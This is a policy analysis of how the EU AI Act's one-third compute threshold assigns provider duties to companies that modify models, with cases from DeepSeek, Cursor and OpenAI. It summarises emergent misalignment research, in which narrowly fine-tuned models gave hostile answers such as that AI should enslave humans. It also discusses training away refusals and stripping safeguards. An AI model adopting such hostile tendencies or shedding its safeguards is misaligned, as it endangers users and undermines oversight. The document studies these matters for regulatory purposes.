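Teichmann proposes dividing duties between companies by giving more responsibility to the company that controls the relevant part of the model, can foresee the harm, benefits economically, or can prevent the harm. He thinks a small company that fine-tunes an open model for a niche use might reasonably have to document the model's limits and test that use, while the original developer remains responsible for fundamental improvements.

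Under these principles, the original developer should be responsible for most dangers already in the model, but not for new ones that a modifier adds. Suppose a biotechnology company has unpublished results from thousands of experiments testing which mutations help a virus infect human cells. It fine-tunes a model on them, using a tiny fraction of the original training compute. The original developer has never seen the data and may not know it exists.

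The biotechnology company controls the data, can foresee what the model might learn and expects to benefit from the result. It employs virologists, although it may lack experience in testing AI models. Under Teichmann's principles, it should do most of the testing, perhaps with the original developer's help. BSA would probably agree, since it accepts that a modifier that significantly increases a model's core capabilities and risks should be a provider. Under AFME's approach, the company might avoid a provider's duties, because it has improved one of the model's skills without expanding its range of tasks.

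A safety margin would not solve this problem, because a developer can allow for modified versions scoring somewhat higher on its existing tests but not for skills it never thought to test.

#### What the Commission's premise implies

In paragraph 65 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that the original provider cannot be expected to foresee the effects of a modification that uses more compute than the one-third threshold. The Commission does not claim, and it does not follow, that the provider can foresee the effects of every smaller modification. But the provider needs to be able to foresee most of those effects if it is to be the only company responsible for smaller modifications.

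The original developer can foresee many small modifications, even without knowing what each customer will do. For example, it can predict that somebody will train away the model's refusals, connect it to new tools or teach it more chemistry, and it can try these changes itself before release. If the original provider remains responsible for smaller modifications because they are foreseeable, its risk assessment should include such trials. The guidelines only imply this, whereas Williams and colleagues want regulators to require it explicitly.

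The biotechnology company's modification is small, but the original provider could not foresee its effects. The Commission's reason for making modifiers responsible therefore applies to the company, even though it does not meet the indicative criterion. A large modification can also be fairly predictable. If a company uses half the original compute to train a model on more text of the same kind, the original provider might forecast the result quite well from its own experience. Because foreseeability depends on what the modifier does as well as how much compute it uses, it gives only limited support to a threshold based on compute alone.

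### Which modifiers should still have duties

Williams and colleagues want any exemption for modifiers to be temporary. They recommend that policymakers first issue voluntary guidance. Under this guidance, a modifier that suspects it has increased a model's risks would assess those risks before release, possibly with the original developer. They think guidance alone is not enough because many small firms lack the resources to follow it. Liability law can deal with unexpected harms, but only after they happen, and victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless.

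Policymakers should also investigate whether modified models are causing harm. If they find enough harm despite the guidance and the duties on original developers, the case for regulating some modifiers becomes stronger. Any criterion for choosing those modifiers should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. The number of employees, one of the examples Williams and colleagues list, is easy to check but a poor proxy, since two people can remove a model's refusals.

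One proposed rule would apply only if the original model was already regulated. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had another reason to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk. These reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks relevant to high-risk fields, or the use of a lot of compute.

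For the compute criterion, Williams and colleagues suggest starting at perhaps 10% of the threshold at which original developers become subject to regulation. Ten percent of the EU's systemic-risk marker of 10^25 FLOP would be 10^24 FLOP. For an original model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, the Commission's one-third threshold is about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, roughly 13 times as high.

A modifier covered by this rule would have to register with the authorities and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against the risk. It could rely on the original developer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) if its changes did not undermine that argument. This would often be much less work than a full assessment under Article 55. Aviation regulators similarly require a company that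 modifies a certified aircraft to get a supplemental certificate, which covers the change and its effects on the original design.

Much would depend on the standard for relying on the original assessment. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposed that a modified model need only score no higher than the original in most categories of benchmarks, instead of on every benchmark. It listed six possible categories, including autonomy and advanced software engineering. A model could improve greatly in those two, which are relevant to cyberattacks, and still meet this condition.

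The rule Williams and colleagues sketch would cover the biotechnology company, which has good reason to suspect a new danger, and a company that deliberately removes a model's refusals using very little compute. But a company that weakens refusals by accident, by training on harmless customer letters, might have no duties because it never checked. Consequence scanning would at least require it to look for problems.

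The original developer could reduce this gap by warning customers about the kinds of fine-tuning that tend to weaken safeguards. Its warnings would then help determine which customers had duties, so a developer that wanted to avoid responsibility could warn against almost everything. Regulators would have to check whether the warnings were based on tests.

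## Does the compute share track changes in capability and risk?

The Commission expects a model to change significantly once a modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its critics think modifications using far less compute can have the same effect. We can answer part of this factual question using published experiments and training costs.

The evidence concerns changes in both capability and risk. A model can get better at mathematics, for example, without becoming more dangerous, while one that stops refusing harmful requests can become more dangerous even if it gains no new ability. The Article 55 duties are about systemic risk, so higher test scores after a low-compute modification are only indirect evidence that somebody should have tested the model under that article.

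According to the Joint Research Centre, six expert studies informed the guidelines, including one on compute thresholds. In another, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed experiments to link compute to changes in behaviour but did not run them. The best evidence therefore comes from work that companies and researchers did for other reasons.

### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to turn its general model V3 into R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek was modifying its own model, so the one-third criterion would not have applied. But another company could train an open-weight model in a similar way.

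*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an intermediate version that DeepSeek trained only by rewarding correct answers in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On the hardest problems in another mathematics test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. R1-Zero also did well in programming contests and on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

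Training R1 from V3 took 147,000 H800 chip-hours in total, including R1-Zero and the creation of training data. At $2 an hour, that costs $294,000. V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours, according to Willison's notes on DeepSeek's technical report, so the modification used about 5% of the original compute.

Its share of FLOP was probably smaller. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, assumes that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in the original training. At the reinforcement learning rates, 147,000 hours comes to between 2.6×10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* puts V3's original training at 3×10^24 FLOP. The modification therefore used about 1% to 3.5% as much compute as the original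 training, and DeepSeek could have made nine such modifications without reaching a third.

#### How far outsiders can check the figure

Before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI had estimated that the first round of reinforcement learning took 6.1×10^23 FLOP, or 20% of V3's training compute. It suggested doubling that estimate as a cautious allowance for the second round, which would have brought the total to 41%, above the one-third threshold.

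The estimate was too high mainly because Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model generated for each update of its weights. It guessed about 65,000, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but the real number was 512. Epoch AI had called this guess its biggest source of uncertainty.

DeepSeek would have known the right figure all along, which supports the Commission's view that companies can easily apply a compute test to themselves. Anyone else would find the result harder to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute, or to rule out that companies used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold. The Commission can demand a company's records, but it depends on those records being complete.

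#### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's improvement would look smaller if it were measured against a fully trained model. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, which had not yet had the usual training in answering questions, so its score of 15.6% understates what V3 could do after modest further training.

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts already has the ability in some sense, and training may just make the successful approach its usual one. The answer affects how to divide responsibility between the original provider and the modifier. The original provider could discover a rare ability by generating many answers to the same question, and its risk assessment could then cover what happens when a modifier makes that ability dependable.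 The provider would have more trouble anticipating an ability that appears only after the new training.

### A modifier far above the line

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. Users found signs that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed this. A Cursor vice president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor's own training used about three times the original model's compute, or nine times the Commission's threshold.

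He may have meant chip-hours instead of FLOP, which would overstate Cursor's share. But that share would still be 43% even if all of Cursor's training ran at the lowest efficiency Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, and all of Moonshot's ran at the highest it assumes for original training.

The combined compute may also exceed the systemic-risk marker of 10^25 FLOP. If the quarter refers to FLOP, the total passes that marker as long as training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5×10^24. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so it would reach that figure with about 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used for V3. Cursor could therefore be the provider of a model that the Act presumes to have systemic risk, if it offers Composer 2 in the EU and such a specialised model still counts as general-purpose.

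Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the model with its base on three programming benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

These results fit the Commission's expectation that a modification using more than a third of the original model's training compute changes the model significantly, but the size of the change depends on the test. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 with the same tools it used in the evaluation, which probably favours its model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored only slightly higher than the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5 using its own test set-up.

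The report also contains evidence on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. Cursor measured average accuracy and how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. If training only made existing abilities more reliable, the average would rise while the second measure stayed about the same. Both rose, so Cursor concludes that its training increased the range of problems the model could solve.

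#### How large post-training has become

Post-training is any training after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, including reinforcement learning and most fine-tuning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor to Composer 2, released in May 2026, that uses the same Kimi K2.5 base and 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a Cursor graphic that attributes about 85% of the total compute to Cursor's own training. That would be more than five times the compute used for the base model, though this second-hand figure is less certain than the one for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*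 reports that the model ranked third on an outside index of coding agents, so the evidence of its improvement is not limited to Cursor's own benchmark.

Cursor fits the Commission's expectation that modifiers will spend more compute over time. It may also show a limit to the trend, since a company that can afford so much training can eventually build its own model. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor will be the original provider of that model, so the one-third criterion will not apply.

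### Narrow training with broad side effects

Fine-tuning on a small, specialised dataset can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

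On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the examples contained the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not have the same effect, so the apparent bad intent in the original examples seems to matter more than the code.

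The modification used very little compute. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the dataset contained 3 million tokens. For an original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.00002% of the original training, and the modifier would need to do about 1.7 million times as much training to reach a third of the original compute.

Later work found stronger effects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported misaligned answers up to 40% of the time from models trained on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. Even a model with only half a billion parameters showed the effect. An updated version of Betley and colleagues' study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50% in some cases. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the change,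 so a small amount of compute can also repair a model's behaviour.

These experiments are strong evidence that compute is a poor measure of changes in a model's tendencies. They are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because the researchers chose harmful training data and test questions that would reveal the problem. A company that trains a model on its product manuals has little reason to expect the same result, but one that uses its old software could include insecure code without noticing.

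A change can also be harmful without creating a systemic risk. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) contains a sample report on a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. A hospital would want to know this before using the model, but whether the drop threatened public health on the scale the Act requires for a systemic risk would depend on how many people relied on the model.

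### OpenAI's worst-case test

Researchers can study dangerous modifications more directly by trying to make them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to learn what a skilled and well-funded attacker could achieve after downloading the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports the results.

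In both fields, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, the fine-tuned model may have slightly increased capabilities in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

This is the best evidence here that adding dangerous capabilities is harder than improving mathematics scores. The researchers had expertise and compute that few modifiers could match, but still could not bring the model up to the level of a leading closed one.

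However, OpenAI asked in this study whether releasing the weights would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere, while the Commission's one-third criterion compares a modified model with its original. A modification could greatly increase a model's skill in biology and still leave it behind o3.

The result also depends on the starting model. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Under the Commission's assumptions about chip speed and efficiency, that is about 3.7×10^24 FLOP, well below the systemic-risk marker. The same fine-tuning might produce a much more dangerous model if it started from a stronger one, so OpenAI's 2025 finding cannot be assumed to hold for the open-weight models of late 2026.

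### How techniques escape compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that can give a developer the capabilities of a regulated model without using enough training compute to trigger regulation. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and addresses fixed thresholds, such as the Act's 10^25 FLOP. A relative threshold closes only some of these loopholes.

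A developer can start with a model just below a fixed compute threshold and fine-tune it. Pistillo and Villalobos recognise that the Act largely deals with this by counting cumulative compute. A US executive order, since revoked, did not clearly do so, and for that order they recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute.

They derived this figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates training compute to test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In the version they use, loss falls in proportion to

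C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute. Loss varies by about 1% for unrelated reasons, so they look for a fall of 2% to be confident of a real improvement. That takes 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The same formula predicts that a third more compute would reduce loss by about 4.2%, twice the smallest change they consider detectable. This somewhat supports the Commission's expectation, at least for a company that continues training a model on general text. But the formula describes more training of the same kind, so it cannot show how much a model learns from data chosen to teach one skill. A measurable fall in loss is also not necessarily a significant change in the legal sense.

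In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs instead of learning everything from ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They also describe related reinforcement learning methods in which the new model can surpass the model it learned from.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six of other companies' models, Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples, most of them reasoning examples. It went through the data two or three times. If the samples averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, three passes make about 19 billion tokens. For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is a compute share of 0.13%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the resulting models were better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same originals. DeepSeek also spent 5,000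 chip-hours creating training data, but the share would still be far below a third if those were counted.

Distilled models can easily stay below the one-third criterion, because most of the compute goes into training the teacher, which the Commission does not count. A developer could train a very capable teacher, never release it, and sell only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first proposal would cover many small models, since developers often train on text generated by leading chatbots.

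A developer can expand a trained model by adding untrained parameters and then training the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. In published experiments, this took 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch.

Expanding a small model into a larger one is less useful for avoiding a relative compute threshold than a fixed one. In one of the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the small model accounted for 1% of the total compute, so the expansion used 99 times the original amount. Even if expansion used 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch, a company could stay below the one-third threshold only if training the larger model from scratch would take less than about 1.4 times the original model's compute. With a saving of 50%, the company would exceed the threshold whenever training the expanded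 model from scratch would take at least as much compute as the original.

A developer can use extra compute at run time by letting a model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and programming, the benefit can continue well beyond that.

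A model can become more capable without further training. In a small-scale example, DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME math questions from 77.9% to 86.7% by having the model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer. This used no training compute, so its share of the original training compute was zero.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra run-time computation into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. They acknowledge that cost limits this loophole, because a company pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model. This is expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but less so for an attacker who needs to find one security flaw. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* finds that harder tasks need a lot of run-time computation, but that the cost of reaching a given level of capability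 falls quickly.

### Where the model ends

None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) examines imposes duties based on run-time computation. The Act's one-third criterion also doesn't cover extra run-time computation, because it applies only to changes to a model, and running a model for longer doesn't change it.

To decide which changes affect the model, Sun and colleagues apply their definition of a model, as trained parameters and architecture, to the usual parts of a language-model product:

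| Component | Part of the model? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes |
| Low-rank adapter added by fine-tuning | Yes |
| System prompt | No |
| Documents supplied by retrieval | No |
| Setting for how random the answers are | No |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Only if it has trained parameters, and even then not always |

Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights untouched, so a modifier might argue that it has only attached an adapter to an unchanged model. Sun and colleagues reject this argument because the adapter contains trained parameters and cannot work alone. The modifier has changed the model, although it will almost certainly have used far less than a third of the original compute.

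When a company turns a model into an agent by giving it a web browser, a memory and a program for planning long tasks, it builds a system around the model without modifying the model itself. This supporting software, often called scaffolding, can make a model much more useful to an attacker. Lowering the one-third threshold to 15% or 1% would not bring scaffolding under the criterion, which counts only the compute used to modify the model.

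When a technical definition is too narrow for a law's purpose, Sun and colleagues recommend that lawmakers extend the law explicitly instead of stretching the word "model". This seems right for scaffolding. If legislators want companies that build powerful agents to test those agents for systemic risk, a rule about agents would be clearer than treating a new set of tools as a new model.

The definition does not settle how much a model has to change before its modifier becomes a provider, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that it does. They criticise Hacker and Holweg, as well as Pacchiardi and colleagues, for trying to measure modifications before establishing what the model is. Establishing this first matters less for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model under any reasonable definition.

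### What compute does predict

Despite these loopholes, Pistillo and Villalobos defend compute thresholds as a simple first filter. Fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much as the original training, and they cite research suggesting that it rarely alters a model's general capabilities. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. Requiring a systemic-risk assessment for each would produce a huge number of reports about models that pose little danger.

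They also note an exception, in which researchers greatly improved a model's performance on various tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. A threshold that excludes small modifications will therefore classify most of them correctly but miss some that greatly improve performance.

Compute also predicts change fairly well when the method stays the same. As Cursor continued training Kimi K2.5 on code, the model's loss on Cursor's own software fell by about the same amount each time the compute doubled. Separately, Cursor trained a smaller Qwen model with three amounts of compute, then gave each version identical reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows that the versions with lower loss also did better after the reinforcement learning.

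This relationship does not hold across methods. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised a mathematics score by 62 percentage points with a few per cent of the original compute. Cursor's training used about three times the original compute and raised its Terminal-Bench score by 14 points. The tests and starting models are too different for an exact comparison, but these results give no reason to expect that training with a third of the original compute would change capability by the same amount in both cases. A separate threshold for each method, which Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested, would fit this evidence better than a single threshold.

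Companies might also avoid the threshold by training just below it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies ways to follow the wording of the Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. For a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, a modification that reaches the threshold costs around $15 million at $2 per chip-hour. A company that had planned to use 40% of the original compute would probably not accept a worse model just to save €400,000, though the Article 55 duties may cost more and can delay a release. Deliberate avoidance is a smaller problem than the many useful modifications that need very little compute.

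### Capability gains and systemic risk

The table sets the main examples against the one-third line and gives their bearing on systemic risk.

| Change | Share of original training compute | Bearing on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | About 1% to 5% | Indirect: better reasoning, including in science and programming |
| Distillation from R1 into other models | About 0.1% | Indirect: better reasoning |
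| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | About 300% | Indirect: better programming |
| GPT-4o trained on insecure code | About 0.00002% | Changed tendencies, no demonstrated gain in ability |
| R1-Zero with several answers per question | 0% | Indirect: better mathematics |

DeepSeek's results show that a modification can significantly change a model's capabilities with well under a third of the compute used to train the original model. Under the Commission's rule, a significant change in capabilities is enough to make the modifier a provider, so the indicative one-third criterion would wrongly exclude another company that made a similar modification.

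To establish that systemic risk had changed, researchers would also have to show that the model had improved at something dangerous, such as finding security flaws, and that the possible harm was widespread. The improvement would have to bring the model near the level of the most advanced models, because the Act ties systemic risk to their capabilities. Better programming skills make a model more useful for cyberattacks, but neither DeepSeek's nor Cursor's benchmark results measure how much.

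Emergent misalignment comes closer to a systemic risk in one respect, since the Code of Practice lists loss of human control among the risks that providers must assess. A model that expresses hostility towards people in conversation may also behave badly as an agent. But Betley and colleagues mostly tested answers to questions, and a hostile answer is much easier to produce than a workable plan. The danger would be greater in a model that was already highly capable, because a change in its tendencies could matter without any gain in ability.

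In its study, OpenAI tested directly for dangerous capabilities and found little beyond what other models could already do. This is some evidence for the Commission's approach, but the study covers only one model, two fields and the state of the art in mid-2025.

In a better test, researchers would modify a current systemic-risk model with, for example, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 33% of its original training compute, using several methods and kinds of data. They would then run the same tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks on every version. If the measured risks rose steadily with compute whatever the method, the one-third criterion would have good empirical support. If they depended mainly on the data, the Commission would have a reason to name particular kinds of training in its guidelines. Few organisations could run this experiment, and they might have to keep the most informative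 results secret because they would reveal which low-compute modifications are the most dangerous.

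## Who answers for open-weight derivatives?

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the original provider can inspect the job and shut down the result. It can do neither once it has published the model's weights, and deleting the original files does not remove the copies on other people's machines. People also modify each other's versions, so a model in use may have been modified several times since the original provider tested it.

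The original provider cannot test versions it doesn't know about. The latest modifier may be a student, an anonymous account, or a company that doesn't know what the previous modifier did.

### What the open-source exemptions cover

The Act exempts open-source providers only from the documentation duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative, and these exemptions never apply to systemic-risk models. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission reasons that published weights make a model transparent but reveal little about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

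A modifier that becomes a provider has to qualify for the open-source exemption through its own release. The original model's open-source licence may allow modified versions to be redistributed on proprietary terms, or it may require the same or comparable terms. A modifier that releases its version on proprietary terms must document its changes, even if the original provider was exempt. Under Recital 109, the modifier is expected to add to existing technical documentation, but an exempt provider may never have written any, because it only has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations.

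The exemptions also limit the licence terms that providers can impose on modifiers. Orrick advises original providers to make licensees report their modifications and accept audits, but warns that such terms could make an open-source provider lose its exemptions. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but expects the licence to let anyone alter the model freely. A provider could therefore probably ban using the model to design weapons, but probably could not ban training away its refusals.

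The AI Act's open-source exemptions do not cover systemic-risk models, so the provider of such a model has none to lose if its licence requires everyone who modifies the model to report their changes. But the provider would struggle to enforce this requirement against people it cannot identify.

### Open-weight models near the systemic-risk marker

Whether an open-weight model's original provider has to test it for systemic risk depends mainly on the 10^25 FLOP marker. Developers rarely publish a FLOP total, but outsiders can often estimate one. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and then built Kimi K2.5 by training it on about 15 trillion more, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so

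C ≈ 6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9×10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission's formula for training compute uses the total number of parameters, which is right for the dense models it describes. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only a small part of them at a time. A modifier that used the total by mistake would get 1.9×10^26 FLOP and set the one-third threshold more than 30 times too high.

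The table gives estimates for several models with downloadable weights.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | Above the marker |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1×10^25 | Above, but a less precise estimate |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8×10^25 | Above |
| Kimi K3 | More than 10^25 if trained on over 16 trillion tokens | Probably above |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7×10^24 | Just below |
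| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8×10^24 | Below |

The figures for Llama, Mistral and Nemotron come from Epoch AI's list of models above the marker. All three models date from 2024, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model uses 104 billion parameters per token. It would pass the marker if it were trained on about half as many tokens as Kimi K2.5. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that developers can fine-tune them.

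DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates the gap left when the Commission dropped its condition on combined compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute is right, a modifier could push it past 10^25 FLOP by adding about 3%, at a cost of roughly $340,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The modifier would not become a provider under the one-third criterion, because 3% is far below that threshold. The estimate is close enough to 10^25 FLOP that the original model may already exceed it.

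Models below the marker can be as capable as models above it. Kimi K2.5, which is below it, scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while Anthropic's closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with an estimated 3.3×10^25 FLOP, scores 142. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. A modifier can therefore start with a near-frontier model whose original provider has no Article 55 duties, unless the Commission designates the model.

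### Chains of modifications

Suppose company A trains a model and releases the weights. Company B modifies the model using 30% of A's compute, and company C then modifies B's version using the same amount. B's version took 130% of A's compute in total, so C has added 30/130, or 23%. Together, B and C have added 60% of A's compute, but neither has crossed the one-third threshold.

The Commission compares "the modification" with "the original model" and does not explain what these terms mean in a chain. At least three readings are possible:

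| Comparison | B's share | C's share | New provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each modification with the version it started from | 30% | 23% | None |
| Each modification with A's model | 30% | 30% | None |
| All modifications so far with A's model | 30% | 60% | C |

The choice between the first two readings matters for C if C uses more compute. Using 40% of A's compute would add 31% to B's version but 40% to A's model. A's model is arguably a reasonable baseline, because B's version is legally still A's model if B's change was too small to create a new one. But the Commission counts inherited training when it calculates a model's cumulative compute, which supports using B's version instead.

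C can be cautious by using A's published figure, which gives the lower threshold and is also practical when B has not disclosed its compute.

Adding up all the modifications best fits the Commission's argument about foresight, since A could hardly foresee the effect of a 60% change made by two strangers. But it could be harsh on the last company in the chain. If C had added only 4%, the total would be 34%, and C would become a provider mainly because of B's training. The Commission's wording also seems to refer to a single modification, so C probably does not have to count B's work.

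The gap can grow with each modification. If each modifier adds just under a third of the compute used to train the version it receives, three successive modifiers can raise the total to about 2.4 times A's compute without any of them becoming a provider.

Cumulative compute still determines whether the final model is presumed to have systemic risk. If A used 7×10^24 FLOP, the total for C's model is 1.12×10^25, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold. But A's model was below that threshold, and neither B nor C reached the one-third threshold for modifications, so nobody is responsible for testing C's model under the one-third criterion.

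It is also unclear whether successive changes by one company count together toward the threshold. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not address this and advises modifiers to keep a running total. If each change counted separately, a company could avoid the threshold by splitting a large training run into instalments. The Commission could respond that the instalments are one modification, especially if the company planned them together.

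#### Merged models

Merging makes a chain of derivatives harder to trace because the merged model has more than one parent. People usually merge models derived from the same original, since averaging the weights of unrelated models rarely works. The guidelines count the compute behind the merged weights toward the new model's cumulative total, but do not specify how to treat compute from a shared ancestor.

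Suppose two modifiers each add 5×10^23 FLOP to the same 8×10^24 FLOP model, and a third person merges their versions. If the original training counts once, the total is 9×10^24 FLOP. If it counts separately for each parent, the total is 1.7×10^25 FLOP and the merged model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Counting it once makes more sense, because that training happened only once.

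The one-third test is less clear. Merging the models may take only minutes on an ordinary computer but, as with a merger of two separately trained models, the guidelines don't specify whether the parent models' earlier training counts as part of the modification. They also don't specify which parent is the original model.

### Composer 2 under the criterion

Cursor's Composer 2 shows how the criterion might apply to a real derivative. Cursor's own training accounted for about three quarters of the total compute, according to a statement eWeek reported. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) gives a figure of 85% for Composer 2.5.

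Multiplying these shares out from Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5 gives a rough estimate of each model's compute. The shares may be of chip time instead of FLOP, so the table also shows a low estimate, which assumes that Cursor's chips ran at a seventh of the efficiency of Moonshot's. That is the widest gap between the efficiencies Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning and for original training.

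| Estimate | Cursor's own training (FLOP) | Share of Kimi K2.5's compute | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, shares measure FLOP | 1.7×10^25 | 300% | 2.3×10^25 |
| Composer 2, low estimate | 2.5×10^24 | 43% | 8.3×10^24 |
| Composer 2.5, shares measure FLOP | 3.3×10^25 | 570% | 3.9×10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, low estimate | 4.7×10^24 | 81% | 1.05×10^25 |

Cursor crosses the one-third threshold in every row, so on these estimates it would be the provider of both models if it offers them in the EU. It is less certain that Composer 2 is presumed to have systemic risk, because the low estimate is below 10^25. That estimate may be too low. *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor trained on Nvidia B300 chips, which perform more operations per hour than older chips, so a comparison of chip time would understate Cursor's share if Moonshot used older ones.

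It is also unclear which compute Cursor has to count. Kimi K2.5 appears to be below the systemic-risk marker, so the narrower definition of training compute probably applies to the one-third test. Under that definition, Cursor might be able to leave out the compute its model used to generate attempts at programming tasks during reinforcement learning. If the reported shares measure FLOP, Cursor would stay below the one-third threshold only if less than a ninth of its compute went directly into updating the weights. That seems unlikely, because Cursor also trained the model on a large body of code, and all the compute used for that training counts.

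Composer 2 answers questions, writes plans, searches the web and runs commands, so Cursor would have only a weak argument that it is too specialised to be a general-purpose model, as a speech-transcription model is.

Three companies were involved, but responsibility for the modification is fairly clear because Cursor controlled how the weights changed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosting platform under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks generated the model's attempts at tasks, while Cursor ran the training and sent the updated weights to Fireworks.

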